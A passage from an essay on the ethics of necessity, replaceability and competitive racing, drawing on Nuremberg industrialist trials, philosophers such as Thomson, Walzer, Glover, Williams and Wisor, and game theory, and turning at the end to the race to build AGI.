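The Krupp judges convicted eleven of the twelve defendants in 1948. Vanderbilt University's account of the trial treats their wholesale rejection of the necessity defence as a key difference from the other industrialists' cases. The judges themselves said the facts were different. They held that a threat provides a defence only if it makes the accused do something he would not otherwise have done. The Flick tribunal had found that its defendants did not want to use foreign workers or prisoners of war, except in Weiss and Flick's pursuit of the freight-car quota. The Krupp firm, by contrast, had shown an "ardent desire" to employ forced labour.

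In *United States v Krupp*, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal also considered what the defendants had stood to lose. According to the War Crimes Commission's summary, the judges thought the worst likely punishment for refusing was that Krupp would lose his plant and the others their posts. They raised this under the rule that the remedy must not be out of proportion to the evil avoided. They clearly thought the loss of a business too small to justify enslaving people, though they did not hold that such a loss can never matter. They went further and observed that even in a concentration camp the defendants would have been no worse off than their thousands of victims.

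The Krupp defendants also cited the emergency facing the German war economy in their defense. In *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, extracts published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the judges answered that the people who drafted the laws of war knew one side must lose. If a belligerent could ignore those laws whenever it judged its own position critical, they said, there would be no laws of war left. The same is true of safety rules in business, because some firms will always be losing, and they are the most tempted to cut corners.

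The defendants in Krupp and Flick faced a police state, and their victims were enslaved, not just put at risk, so the cases are more useful for their reasoning than for their facts. A firm that lobbies for a faster schedule, or races eagerly when it could stay in business at a slower pace, is in Weiss's position, not that of the four men the Flick tribunal acquitted.

### Killing a bystander to save oneself

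Thomson defended a conclusion like Hale's in a 1991 paper, "Self-Defense". She begins with a man who is driving a truck at you to kill you. You may kill him if you can't stop him any other way. He is about to violate your right that he not kill you, so he has no right that you not kill him. She thinks this holds even if he isn't to blame, perhaps because someone has drugged him.

Thomson argues that a bystander keeps his right not to be killed by you, because he is not about to violate any of your rights. She concludes that you may not save your life by deflecting a runaway vehicle onto him, using him as a shield, or knocking him off a narrow bridge that is your only escape route. Other philosophers, including Michael Otsuka, reject her view that you may kill a blameless attacker in self-defense. Otsuka rejects it because he thinks such attackers are morally like bystanders, and he agrees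 with her that you may not kill bystanders. Hobbes is a more serious opponent, since he thought that nobody could give up the right to preserve his own life.

Thomson's argument is about killing and would be too strict if applied to every risk. Suppose a man escaping from a murderer drives fast through a town and gives each of 100 pedestrians an extra one-in-a-million chance of death. Hardly anyone would object. But if he gave each of 10,000 people an extra 3% chance of death, he would kill 300 people on average to save himself. A person's survival can therefore justify imposing some risk on bystanders, but he may not count his life as worth more than theirs.

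A government can reply that it is protecting millions of lives. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson held that a bystander may divert a trolley from five workers onto one, so her argument about what people may do to save themselves does not settle what they may do to save many others.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer defends an exception for political communities in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He says that a country faces a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill, when a danger is imminent and of an extraordinary kind. His main example is the threat of a Nazi victory. He argues that leaders in such an emergency may override the rights of innocent people if nothing else will save the country.

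Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain had few other ways to strike at Germany, and its bombers were so inaccurate that they could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer thinks the bombing may have been defensible then. But it continued and grew much heavier after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Britain was no longer close to defeat. He condemns the later raids, including the one on Dresden in 1945, even if they helped to shorten the war. He also thinks leaders who rightly kill innocent people in an emergency remain guilty, an instance of the problem of dirty hands.

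Walzer accepts that a private person may attack only his attackers, even to save his own life, but he thinks a community may do more. He admits that he isn't sure he can explain why. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he suggests that a community carries a way of life from past generations to future ones, so that its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of its present members. If he is right, a community's survival is the kind of relevant difference that step 3 allows.

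The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer's exception is biased towards states. A persecuted people without a state, or a revolutionary movement, may also be fighting for the survival of a community, and by the same reasoning would be entitled to kill civilians. Walzer does not want to permit terrorism, so he needs a reason to refuse these groups what he allows Britain. Coady thinks it is better to drop the exception.

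Another objection is that leaders are poor judges of emergencies. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914 to win a quick victory over France, its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law". In *State responsibility*, the International Law Commission calls this perhaps the classic abuse of the plea of necessity. A defender of Walzer can reply that Germany failed his test, but the chancellor believed, or at least claimed, that his country was fighting for its life, and every government in this position will say the same.

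It is also hard to show that the killing will work. Even in 1940, nobody could be confident that bombing cities would save Britain, but it was certain to kill civilians. Walzer accepts this and describes the decision as a kind of wager. The people whose lives the leaders are wagering might reasonably object that the chance of success is too low.

### Market share, bankruptcy and conquest

**Lost market share** fails every condition. Losing customers doesn't endanger anyone's safety. Some legislatures exclude it from the defence. The *Maine Revised Statutes*, for example, cover only "imminent physical harm". Firm A has other ways to respond, such as lowering its prices or improving its product. Rushing would kill 300 more people on average in return for business that would mostly go to B anyway. Firm A also chose to enter a competitive market, where any firm can expect to lose customers.

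Bankruptcy meets more of the conditions for necessity. Suppose A's bank will call in its loans next month unless A builds in haste. The danger to A is grave and imminent, and if B caused it by selling below cost, A may not be responsible for it. But A could look for a buyer or ask a court to reorganise its debts. Even if it could do neither, the harm would be that its workers lost their jobs and its shareholders their investment. Those losses are serious, but the Krupp judges thought them small compared with the harm to the victims, and they would be small compared with an extra 3% chance of killing everyone in a town.

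Conquest is the strongest case for necessity because it is grave by any standard, but it is often not imminent. A rival's lead in some technology may make conquest possible in ten years' time, but far from certain. A threatened state may also have alternatives, such as alliances, ordinary defences, or an agreement with the rival. If it started the race or has substantially driven it, it also helped to create the danger it cites as its justification.

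Suppose a state meets all these conditions. A hasty weapons programme would reduce its chance of conquest from 10% to 5%, and conquest would kill 100,000 of its citizens, so haste would save 5,000 of them on average. It would also add three percentage points to the chance of destroying a town of 10,000 people across the border, or 300 deaths on average. A simple choice of evils favours haste. Walzer might permit it if the conqueror were terrible enough, since he measures the danger by more than the number of deaths. Thomson's argument, if extended from killing to grave risks, would forbid it, because the townspeople are bystanders whom the state would endanger to protect its own citizens. Article 25 seems to favour the town if read strictly, and perhaps the state on the Commission's reading. Competent people disagree about cases like this one, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice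 left open a related question about nuclear weapons and the survival of a state.

There is much less room for disagreement when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose a state of 40 million people could avoid conquest only by adding one percentage point to the chance that everyone on Earth dies. With eight billion people, that is 80 million expected deaths. Even if conquest would kill all of the state's citizens, and taking the risk were certain to prevent it, the expected deaths would be twice the number avoided. The state could answer that its rival would go on to kill or enslave most of humanity. That might be a good argument if it were true, but it rests on the rival being a worse actor and no longer on the state's right to protect itself.

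### What duress can excuse

When necessity does not justify an act, duress may still excuse the person who did it. Under section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, a defendant has this defence if someone coerced him with unlawful force, or a threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. He loses the defence if he recklessly put himself in a situation where coercion was likely. English law, following Hale, does not allow duress as a defence to murder, but the Code has no such exception.

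Ordinary competition is not duress in this sense. B threatens A's sales, not the director's physical safety, and does so lawfully. By contrast, we should hesitate to blame an engineer whose government will imprison his family if he refuses to work on a dangerous weapon. His excuse would not extend to the officials who threatened him.

Even threats from a brutal government may only reduce a person's blame. In a separate opinion at the Nuremberg trial of managers of the chemical company IG Farben, one judge argued that under the law governing the trials, government compulsion could mitigate punishment but not remove guilt. The other Nuremberg judgments were more lenient toward defendants who had acted out of fear, but not toward those who had acted willingly. A passage in the Farben volume, which the Mazal Library reproduces, describes the steel manufacturer Hermann Roechling, like Weiss and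 Flick, as "not moved by a lack of moral choice".

Kant discussed Bacon's plank in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He thought that the man who pushes the other off does wrong, but that the law cannot punish him, because no threat of a later execution can outweigh the fear of drowning now. But a company director usually fears prison more than bankruptcy, so the threat of punishment can deter her. The state can also show sympathy for defendants without making their act legal, as the Crown did when it commuted Dudley and Stephens's death sentences to six months' imprisonment.

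Governments can sometimes plead that they had no time to think. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A minister with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning might meet that standard, and we might forgive a mistake, but a government that spends years planning, funding and building a dangerous technology has had time to consider what it is doing to other people.

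## Whether it matters that someone else would do it

An agent that has had years to think may conclude that holding back would leave outsiders no better off, and perhaps worse off, because a rival would create the same danger or a greater one. This differs from a plea of self-protection, which is a reason for making outsiders suffer for the agent's sake. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on whether the prediction about the rival is right, and on whether a correct prediction is enough to justify the act.

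### Small differences and no difference

People often say that an act makes no difference when it really makes a small one. Glover separates the two cases by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold. A candidate who is one vote ahead wins, and further votes for her do not change the result. A power shortage has a discrimination threshold, which is the point at which people can perceive a difference. If I run an electric heater after the government has asked everyone to save power, the whole community may go without electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Nobody will notice that, but every heater makes the blackout longer.

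Glover argues that harms too small to perceive still count. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they plan to do it again but have moral doubts, so one bandit suggests that each of them take one bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can perceive the loss of a single bean. The bandits eat as much as before and the villagers go just as hungry, yet no bandit has perceptibly harmed any villager. Glover concludes that if 100 people's similar acts together cause a perceptible harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

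Danger to a town usually builds up the way the blackout did. A firm that says its plant hardly matters because many dangerous plants are already nearby is conceding that it makes a small difference, and it is responsible for that difference.

### Harms that people do together

Derek Parfit took these puzzles further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, retold in the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a dial a thousand steps, which leaves the victim in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each turns every victim's dial one step. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) examines Parfit's treatment of such cases, in which many acts, each with a supposedly imperceptible effect, together cause perceptible harm.

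*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that Parfit also held that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong, because it may belong to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If we count only what each shot changed, neither gunman harmed him, since he would have died anyway. Parfit thought it a mistake to count this way, because the man would have lived if neither had fired.

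The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that a group may do wrong together without each of its members doing wrong. On his view, X and Y could each truthfully say that he did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe of two people who have just shot someone. Jackson can reply that we condemn them for what they were trying to do.

Parfit's principle applies most easily when both rivals act. Suppose instead that there is only one site above the town of 10,000, and A builds there while B stands ready to build if A doesn't. We could count B's readiness as part of what endangers the town, since the residents would be safe if A had not built and B had not been ready to take its place. B may then deserve some blame, especially if its readiness led A to build, but A still belongs to the set of parties who together endanger the town.

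It would also be strange if the residents had no complaint against A because B was ready to build the plant. By the same reasoning, they would have no complaint against B if it built the plant, since A was ready to do so. They would have lost their complaint because two firms were willing to endanger them instead of one.

### When a substitute really would step in

Glover's own answer is more favourable to the agent, because he judges acts by their total results. He doesn't think that asking "What if everyone did that?" defeats a scientist's justification for taking a job in weapons research. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the description of the act must include that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. Once it does, asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives the same answer as judging the one scientist's choice by its results.

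He thinks it more promising to look for effects that the scientist has overlooked. A scientist who refuses the job is free to do useful work that his replacement might never have chosen. His refusal on moral grounds may also slightly damage the reputation of weapons research among his colleagues, whereas an applicant who lost the job to him would probably just complain about the shortage of jobs. Refusing also lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

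Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a falling currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, one refusal to join a dangerous industry might make the next refusal easier, though it is hard to predict where such a spiral will begin or how fast it will move.

Glover admits that these effects will not always be enough. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and could find no other work, the side effects may favour taking the job. In that case, Glover accepts the scientist's defence. He also considers a stricter principle, taken from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a person should have no part in an evil even if it will triumph without him. Glover objects that others may suffer so that this person can stay morally pure. He compares this attitude to that of a wicked old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*.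 Her guardian angel is pulling her out of a burning lake by an onion, the only thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her to escape too, she kicks them away, saying it is *her* onion, and the onion breaks.

Glover suggests that refusing appeals to us partly because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We admire the courage of someone who refuses and assume he decided rightly. Glover is right that this doesn't follow, but his point doesn't settle whether the decision was wrong. In a pure replacement case, refusing leaves outsiders no worse off, so the complaint that the refuser keeps his hands clean at others' expense applies only if the substitute would do more harm.

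### George the chemist and one's own wrongs

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a chemist whose substitute would do more harm than he would. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health, has a family to support, and can find little other work. A laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will pursue the research zealously.

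A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and Williams called it an attack on his integrity to ask him to set it aside as soon as someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

Glover replies that people can reconsider their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone who is revolted by animal experiments may decide, after thinking about the medical benefits, that the feeling was exaggerated. Glover also mentions an atheist who still feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday mornings because his parents made him go to church. He is right to give the guilt no weight, however strong it may be. George's scruple is a better guide than the atheist's guilt, since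 chemical weapons do kill people, but it doesn't settle whether his taking the job would lead to more of these weapons or fewer.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, asks whether people should care more about their own wrongs than about other people's. In his example, kidnappers tell their captive to torture one innocent person to death or they will torture a hundred. *Agent-relativists* think the captive should give extra weight to avoiding torture he would commit himself. *Agent-neutralists* think he should care just as much about preventing torture by the kidnappers. Gardner sympathizes with the agent-neutralists because he thinks the avoidance of wrongdoing is everybody's concern.

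That seems to make it hard to explain why I am responsible for my acts in a way that I'm not for yours. Gardner answers with the example of a promise. Only I can keep my promise, but everyone else may have just as much reason to help me keep it. It is up to me to justify my acts, even if my wrongs are no worse than anyone else's.

He also explains that we should usually pay more attention to our own wrongs than to other people's because we can normally prevent our own more easily. We know more about our own plans and can change them more easily. A's director can stop A's plant by withdrawing the proposal, but she can only guess what B will do and has little control over it. This reason no longer applies if building the plant is a reliable way to stop something much worse.

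A still has a reason to withdraw even if B would probably do the same. Suppose there is a 90% chance that B will build an equally dangerous plant on the site if A withdraws. If A builds in haste, the town's risk is 4%. If A withdraws, the risk is 90% of 4%, or 3.6%, which means 40 fewer deaths on average. The argument that B would take A's place requires near certainty about B, and even complete certainty would only make the two outcomes equal.

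### The moral problem of worse actors

The philosopher Scott Wisor has developed the most careful defence of people in George's position. He calls their situation the "moral problem of worse actors". It arises when agent A, who is of average or better moral character, is considering an act that would normally be wrong, and agent B, who is worse, intends to do it if A does not. The consequences would be much worse if B did it. A can easily and reliably foresee both B's intention and those consequences, and only one agent can do the act at a time.

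Under these conditions, Wisor thinks that A's act becomes easier to justify as the difference between the consequences grows, and that A may even have a duty to act if the difference is large enough. In one of his examples, an army captain receives an order to raid a village that he believes poses no grave threat. He expects a handful of deaths if he leads the raid and hundreds if he refuses, because a reckless captain will then lead it instead.

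Companies can face the same problem. Talisman, a Canadian oil company, owned part of a consortium in Sudan whose revenues helped the government wage a civil war. After heavy criticism from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its share to an Indian state oil company. Wisor says the buyer was less responsive to pressure from campaigners and less likely to improve security, environmental and labour practices. Canada, which had regularly pressed Sudan about human rights, also lost influence. He contrasts this with apartheid South Africa, where campaigners could hope to reach most of the countries whose companies might invest. When campaigners can reach most potential investors, a company that withdraws need not worry that a worse one will replace it.

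Wisor rejects the absolute deontologist's view that some acts are wrong whatever anyone else will do. Wisor asks us to imagine that George's refusal would foreseeably lead to a new weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people. It is hard to accept a theory that gives these deaths no weight in George's decision.

An absolute consequentialist compares the results and chooses the better one. Wisor imagines a commander who can lead a massacre of 1,000 innocent people. If he refuses, his deputy will lead it and also break somebody's finger. Consequentialism seems to require the commander to commit genocide to save a finger, which Wisor considers absurd. A consequentialist could reply that refusing would have other effects, such as encouraging soldiers to disobey. But she would still have to accept that conclusion if there were no such effects, and Wisor doesn't claim to have an argument that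 would persuade her.

He therefore gives some weight both to the reasons against the act and to the consequences of leaving it to someone else. This is plausible but imprecise, because he does not say how large the difference has to be. He also makes an exception for the most terrible acts, which he thinks may become permissible but never obligatory.

His conditions also exclude many cases where competitors would like to use his argument. He sets aside equal actors, who would do the same thing with the same results, and cases in which any one of many agents could cause the whole harm, as when hundreds of companies are thinking of dumping toxic waste in a river that one load would spoil. Most importantly, he sets aside harms that add up, because the problem arises only when doing the act blocks the other agent from doing it. If several dealers sell arms in a war zone, and every sale puts more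 weapons in people's hands, a dealer cannot justify his own sales by pointing out that others are worse.

### What the numbers require

If A and B each build in haste, the town's risk is 7.84% (1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784), compared with 4% from B's plant alone. A's entry therefore adds 3.84 percentage points, or 384 deaths on average, without replacing any of B's risk. A would add to the risk even if it were the safer firm. If B's plant carried an 8% risk, A's would raise the total to about 11.7%. A could still defend its entry if its presence made B more careful, but B's risk would have to fall from 8% to less than about 4.2% to offset the danger of A's own plant.

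Now suppose there is only one site, so if one firm builds, the other can't. B's plant would carry an 8% risk and A's hasty plant a 4% risk. If A withdraws and the chance that B then builds is *p*, the town faces a risk of *p* × 8%. A therefore lowers the town's risk by building hastily only if *p* × 8% is more than 4%, which means B must be more than 50% likely to build.

A may also be able to build carefully, at a risk of 1%, and take the chance that the delay will lose the site to B. If the chance of losing it is *q*, the town's risk is

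(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 8% = 1% + 7*q*%.

The risk to the town if A builds carefully is more than 4% only if *q*, the chance that A loses the site to B by taking care, is above three-sevenths, or about 43%. To make the town safer, haste has to be better than both withdrawal and care. Suppose B is 60% likely to build if A withdraws, but only 30% likely to take the site if A is careful. The town's risk is then 4.8% if A withdraws, 4% if it builds in haste and 3.1% if it builds carefully. A director who compares haste only with withdrawal can make a good case for haste, but that comparison leaves out care, the best choice.

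The probabilities A needs depend heavily on how dangerous B is.

| Risk from B's plant | How likely B must be to build if A withdraws | How likely care must be to lose the site |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |
| 5% | More than 80% | More than 75% |
| 8% | More than 50% | More than about 43% |
| 20% | More than 20% | More than about 16% |
| 40% | More than 10% | More than about 8% |

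When B is much more dangerous than A, even a modest chance that B will build may be enough. Wisor similarly advises agents to give the problem less weight as their uncertainty increases, without ignoring it. In his example, the United States considers ending its support for an abusive government and thinks there is a 40% chance that another backer will step in and let promising peace talks collapse. He thinks this chance deserves some weight because the war might then last for decades. In the plant case, if there were a 40% chance that B would build, B's plant would have to carry more than a 10% risk for A's haste to be better than withdrawal.

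These estimates are easy to get wrong. Suppose the director puts the chance that B will build at 60%, when the evidence supports 40%. With B's risk at 8%, she thinks that, on average, haste will save 80 lives compared with withdrawal, when it will lead to 80 more deaths. She also has an interest in the estimate, because A gets the site if she judges B eager and careless. Wisor is right that uncertainty about other people's conduct should not stop us from acting, since we are uncertain about most consequences of our acts. But an error that always favours the person making the estimate needs more correction than the usual discount for uncertainty. An independent inspector could at least examine both firms' designs.

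Some past predictions that someone else would do it were badly wrong, or at least based on weak evidence. When Britain debated abolishing its slave trade, opponents of abolition argued that other countries would expand theirs. Wisor recounts that the prime minister, William Pitt, replied that France was busy with a rebellion in its Caribbean colony and that other countries lacked the capital. Pitt also asked how such an evil could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree.

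### What the better actor still owes

Wisor thinks the act remains "morally objectionable" even when the worse-actor claim succeeds. The captain's victims have lost no rights, unlike a culpable attacker resisted in self-defence. The captain may have a good enough reason to lead the raid, but the reasons against killing the victims still apply and give him further duties.

One is to act with integrity, which Wisor understands differently from Williams. He thinks George's commitments include his family and the people a worse weapon would kill, as well as his opposition to weapons research. George can take the job reluctantly and keep his integrity, but not if he then seeks promotion, collects ever larger bonuses and moves to an even worse weapons firm. In the same way, an oil company may be acting in good faith if it stays in one country with an abusive government, but not if it eagerly signs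 contracts with many such governments and always says that some unnamed competitor would be worse.

Wisor also thinks that an agent should publicly condemn the kind of act it is committing, so that others can hold it to what it says. It should do as little harm as possible and work for rules that would remove the problem. A small group of countries can sometimes start this by agreeing on a standard and penalising those that break it. The agent should also pay a large share of its victims' compensation. If A builds at the site to keep B out, it would have to say openly that the plant is more dangerous than it should be, take every precaution it can without losing the site, and support a safety standard that binds both firms. Opposing that standard while citing B's carelessness would be good evidence that A minds the competition less than it claims.

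Wisor and Glover disagree about what an honest person could do inside such an institution. Wisor imagines George taking the job, making slow progress, and supporting efforts to limit chemical weapons. Glover considers a scientist who works just hard enough to avoid dismissal, and warns that constant deceit may spread to the rest of his life. The scientist may also come to despise himself so much that he can no longer act well. A firm that entered an industry to slow it down would have a similar difficulty, because its investors and employees would want it to succeed and it couldn't stay ahead of B by doing bad work.

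Accepting the worse-actor claim at all could encourage people to abuse it. A firm might even help worse rivals enter the market so that it looks better by comparison. Wisor answers that people already use this justification, and that attaching duties to it should make abuse rarer. He concedes that people should stop promoting his approach if publicising it led to more wrongdoing.

### How people judge replaceable contributors

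Psychologists have tested whether people hold someone less responsible when another person could easily have taken their place. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, ran three experiments with 100 participants each. In each experiment, half read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship. The ship needs one worker from each trade, and if one cannot help, the villagers ask others in the same trade. The other half read about machines made of blue, green and yellow gears, with spare gears in each colour. The ship or machine was always a success, and participants rated how responsible each worker or gear was on a scale from 0 to 100.

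The researchers' model starts from the chance that a replacement would have been available. If each possible replacement *i* would have stepped in with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

If three busy carpenters would each help 25% of the time, the chance that at least one of them would help is about 58%, and it rises to about 98% if each would help 75% of the time. The model predicts that the higher this chance is, the less responsible people will hold the carpenter who did the work.

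In the first experiment, each worker or gear had between zero and three possible replacements. Responsibility ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, most sharply from zero to one. For 32 of the 50 people who judged workers and 37 of the 50 who judged gears, the model described their answers better than the assumption that equal contributions always earn equal responsibility. Some participants held that view, and one explained that the ship needed all three professions however many workers were available.

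The second experiment varied how busy the replacement workers were, or how brittle the spare gears were. A worker whose four replacements were all readily available got an average rating of about 63, compared with about 70 when all four were likely to be busy. So participants considered how available the replacements were, as well as how many there were. The third experiment, with Stanford undergraduates, also varied how available the original worker or gear had been. Replaceability again lowered the ratings. Gears that were less likely to break got more credit, but the effect of workers' own availability was too uncertain to establish.

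*Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2025) corrects the original report's statement that the researchers had randomly assigned participants to judge workers or gears. Instead, the first 50 participants in each experiment judged workers and the next 50 judged gears. This weakens comparisons between the two groups but has much less effect on the main finding, because each participant judged contributors with different numbers of replacements.

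These results help to explain why "someone else would have done it" sounds persuasive, but they do not show that it is a good defence. The experiments measured how much participants thought somebody had *caused* a good result. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for harms, and cite earlier research in which people were more willing to have a mouse killed for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. But participants also gave spare gears less responsibility when they were easy to replace. Gears cannot act wrongly, so a lower rating need not mean that participants thought an act was more permissible. Even with four available replacements, the average worker's rating stayed well above the middle of the scale. And if every participant had given a replaceable worker no responsibility at all, this would still only show what people believe, and a majority could be mistaken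 about whether a hired killer does less wrong because he has many competitors.

### Many small additions

The *marginal risk* of an act is the risk it adds, given what others are doing. It is the right measure of whether one agent's restraint would make outsiders safer. It is a poor test of whether an act is permissible if we apply it to each agent separately, as some AI companies' safety policies allow.

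Suppose the town already has 17 hasty plants above it, each with an independent 4% chance of destroying it, so the residents have about a 50% chance of dying. An eighteenth plant would also have a 4% chance of destroying the town, but in about half of those cases another plant would have done so anyway. It therefore adds only about two percentage points of risk, half as much as the first plant did. A rule that allowed any plant adding less than three points would have kept out the first and let in the eighteenth, so it becomes more permissive as the town becomes more dangerous.

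The test gives an even odder result when either firm would certainly replace the other. A's hasty plant adds no risk, because B would have built an identical one, and the same is true of B's plant. Yet the town faces a 4% chance of destruction that it would not face if both stayed away. Likewise, neither of Parfit's two gunmen changes the outcome individually, but together they do.

The problem can arise even if nobody would replace an owner who stopped. If 400 workshops in the town each store a small quantity of explosives, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of setting off a fire that kills everyone, the combined risk is about 3.9%, nearly as much as one hasty plant creates. Yet each owner can truthfully say that removing his own explosives would leave almost all the danger in place.

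Glover's principle of divisibility gives the natural answer, that each owner is responsible for about one four-hundredth of the danger. With 10,000 residents, a 0.01% risk of killing everyone is one death on average, which looks small only when compared with the risk from the other 399 workshops. Glover thinks that an imperceptible contribution counts for nothing if it never combines with enough others to produce a perceptible harm. That may be true of using an electric heater for an hour, but if every other owner got rid of his explosives, the last workshop would still carry the same risk of killing everyone.

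A defender of the marginal test can reply that an owner controls only his own workshop, so it would be unfair to blame him for the whole 3.9% or to shut him down while the others carry on. But we can reject the marginal test without blaming him for everything. The town could limit the total risk and give each owner a share. If the limit were 1%, it could license 100 workshops of this kind, or require all 400 to cut their risk to about a quarter of its present level.

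A further question is how far enforcement of that limit could go. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) considers a related question: what people may do to defend victims when many attackers would each inflict a small but perceptible harm on a large number of people. If the residents could act only against someone whose own contribution was large, they could never act against the workshops.

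It may also be unfair for an owner to exceed his share. Glover accepts that it is unfair to stand aside while others push a car uphill, because they then have to push harder. He does not think it unfair to skip voting when one's party will win anyway, since this makes voting no more burdensome for anyone else. According to Pomona College's notes on his paper, however, unfairness may be bad even when it puts no extra burden on anyone. The workshops are more like the car, because one owner's extra explosives do burden other people. The other owners must store less if the town keeps to its limit, and the residents bear the extra danger if it doesn't. An owner whose neighbours ignore the limit has a real grievance against them, but the residents are still safer if he keeps to his own share.

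## Whether rivals' conduct changes what one may do

A workshop owner whose neighbours ignore the limit on explosives may say that he is only doing what everyone else does. Competitors often use this defence too. Each says that his rivals are already running the same risks, or that he expects them to start, and asks why he alone should lose out by holding back. This differs from the replacement claim, in which rivals are waiting to take the agent's place.

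### When common practice is a justification

In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), the ethicist Ronald Green argued that common practice can sometimes justify conduct that would otherwise be undesirable, and proposed five conditions for deciding when it does. The first is that holding back would unavoidably harm the agent. An economic loss counts as unavoidable if the agent could escape it only by going out of business. Following Marcus Singer, Green also recognised a limit on using physical violence when nobody's life is in danger.

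The third and fourth conditions concern whether the agent's conduct would encourage or discourage bad conduct by others. Green thinks we should consider not only the direct effects of such conduct but also what would happen if everybody knew it was allowed. He applies this to a case from Bernard Williams in which a murderer offers to spare twenty people if you kill one. Killing the one seems better if we count lives, but Green points out that giving in would invite others to make the same kind of threat.

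The fifth condition is that holding back would lead to something worse. Green associates it with the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that they had to cooperate in German crimes because the Germans would otherwise take direct control and cause even more suffering. He thinks this reasoning was valid, although its factual premise usually turned out to be tragically wrong.

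Firm A could meet the first condition if competition from B would bankrupt it, but it would have much more trouble meeting the others. Rushing a plant isn't violence, but the reason for limiting violence is presumably that it harms people, and the plant might kill 10,000. If everybody knew that a firm may rush whenever its rivals do, any firm could give the others permission by rushing first. A could meet the fifth condition only by showing that its restraint would leave the residents in greater danger, which is a worse-actor claim.

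Richard De George, another business ethicist, replied to Green in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). He observed that children try the "everybody's doing it" argument on their parents without success, and that business people use it to defend paying bribes in countries where bribery is common. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it contained ten just men, but he did not argue that anyone was just because he behaved like his neighbours. This is a good objection to relying only on how many people do something, but Green relies on the losses that holding back would cause and how other people would respond.

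Common practice can also change the effect of an act. If every seller in a market names an inflated opening price, buyers expect it, and a seller who does the same deceives nobody. But a hastily built plant is just as dangerous to the people below it when other firms have built theirs hastily too.

### The prisoner's dilemma

People who say that competition forces them to race often have a *prisoner's dilemma* in mind, where each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the usual case for racing with the payoffs below. The last column applies the game to the two chemical plants and adds the average number of deaths in the town, assuming the plants fail independently.

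| Who hurries | A's payoff | B's payoff | Expected deaths in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 199 |
| Only A | 4 | 0 | 496 |
| Only B | 0 | 4 | 496 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 784 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and nothing by taking care. Hurrying is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both took care.

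This explains why two sensible firms might both hurry, but it doesn't justify their haste, because the payoffs measure only what the firms want and leave out the harm to residents. A's haste adds 297 expected deaths if B is careful and 288 if B hurries. So B's conduct changes how much A loses by holding back, but makes almost no difference to how much A's haste endangers the town.

The game changes if A's director cares about the residents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but suppose for illustration that the numbers are real amounts and that the director counts every 100 expected deaths as a loss of half a unit. She then prefers care if B is careful (about 2.0, against about 1.5 for haste), but still prefers haste if B hurries (about −1.9, against about −2.5 for care). If she instead counts every 100 expected deaths as a loss of one unit, she prefers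 care whatever B does. With these payoffs, B's haste gives her a reason to hurry only if she puts fairly little weight on the residents' lives.

### The assurance game

When the director counts 100 deaths as half a unit, and B's director does the same, they are playing an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Neither is tempted to cheat a careful rival, so each will hold back if confident enough that the other will be careful.

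Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a contest between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is closer to this game even if both states are entirely selfish. They change the payoffs in the table in three steps.

The first change to the model lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because a catastrophe would harm the winner too. Hurried developers might lose control of their systems, or a state that feared losing might attack its rival before the race was over. The lower payoff makes racing less attractive but leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place.

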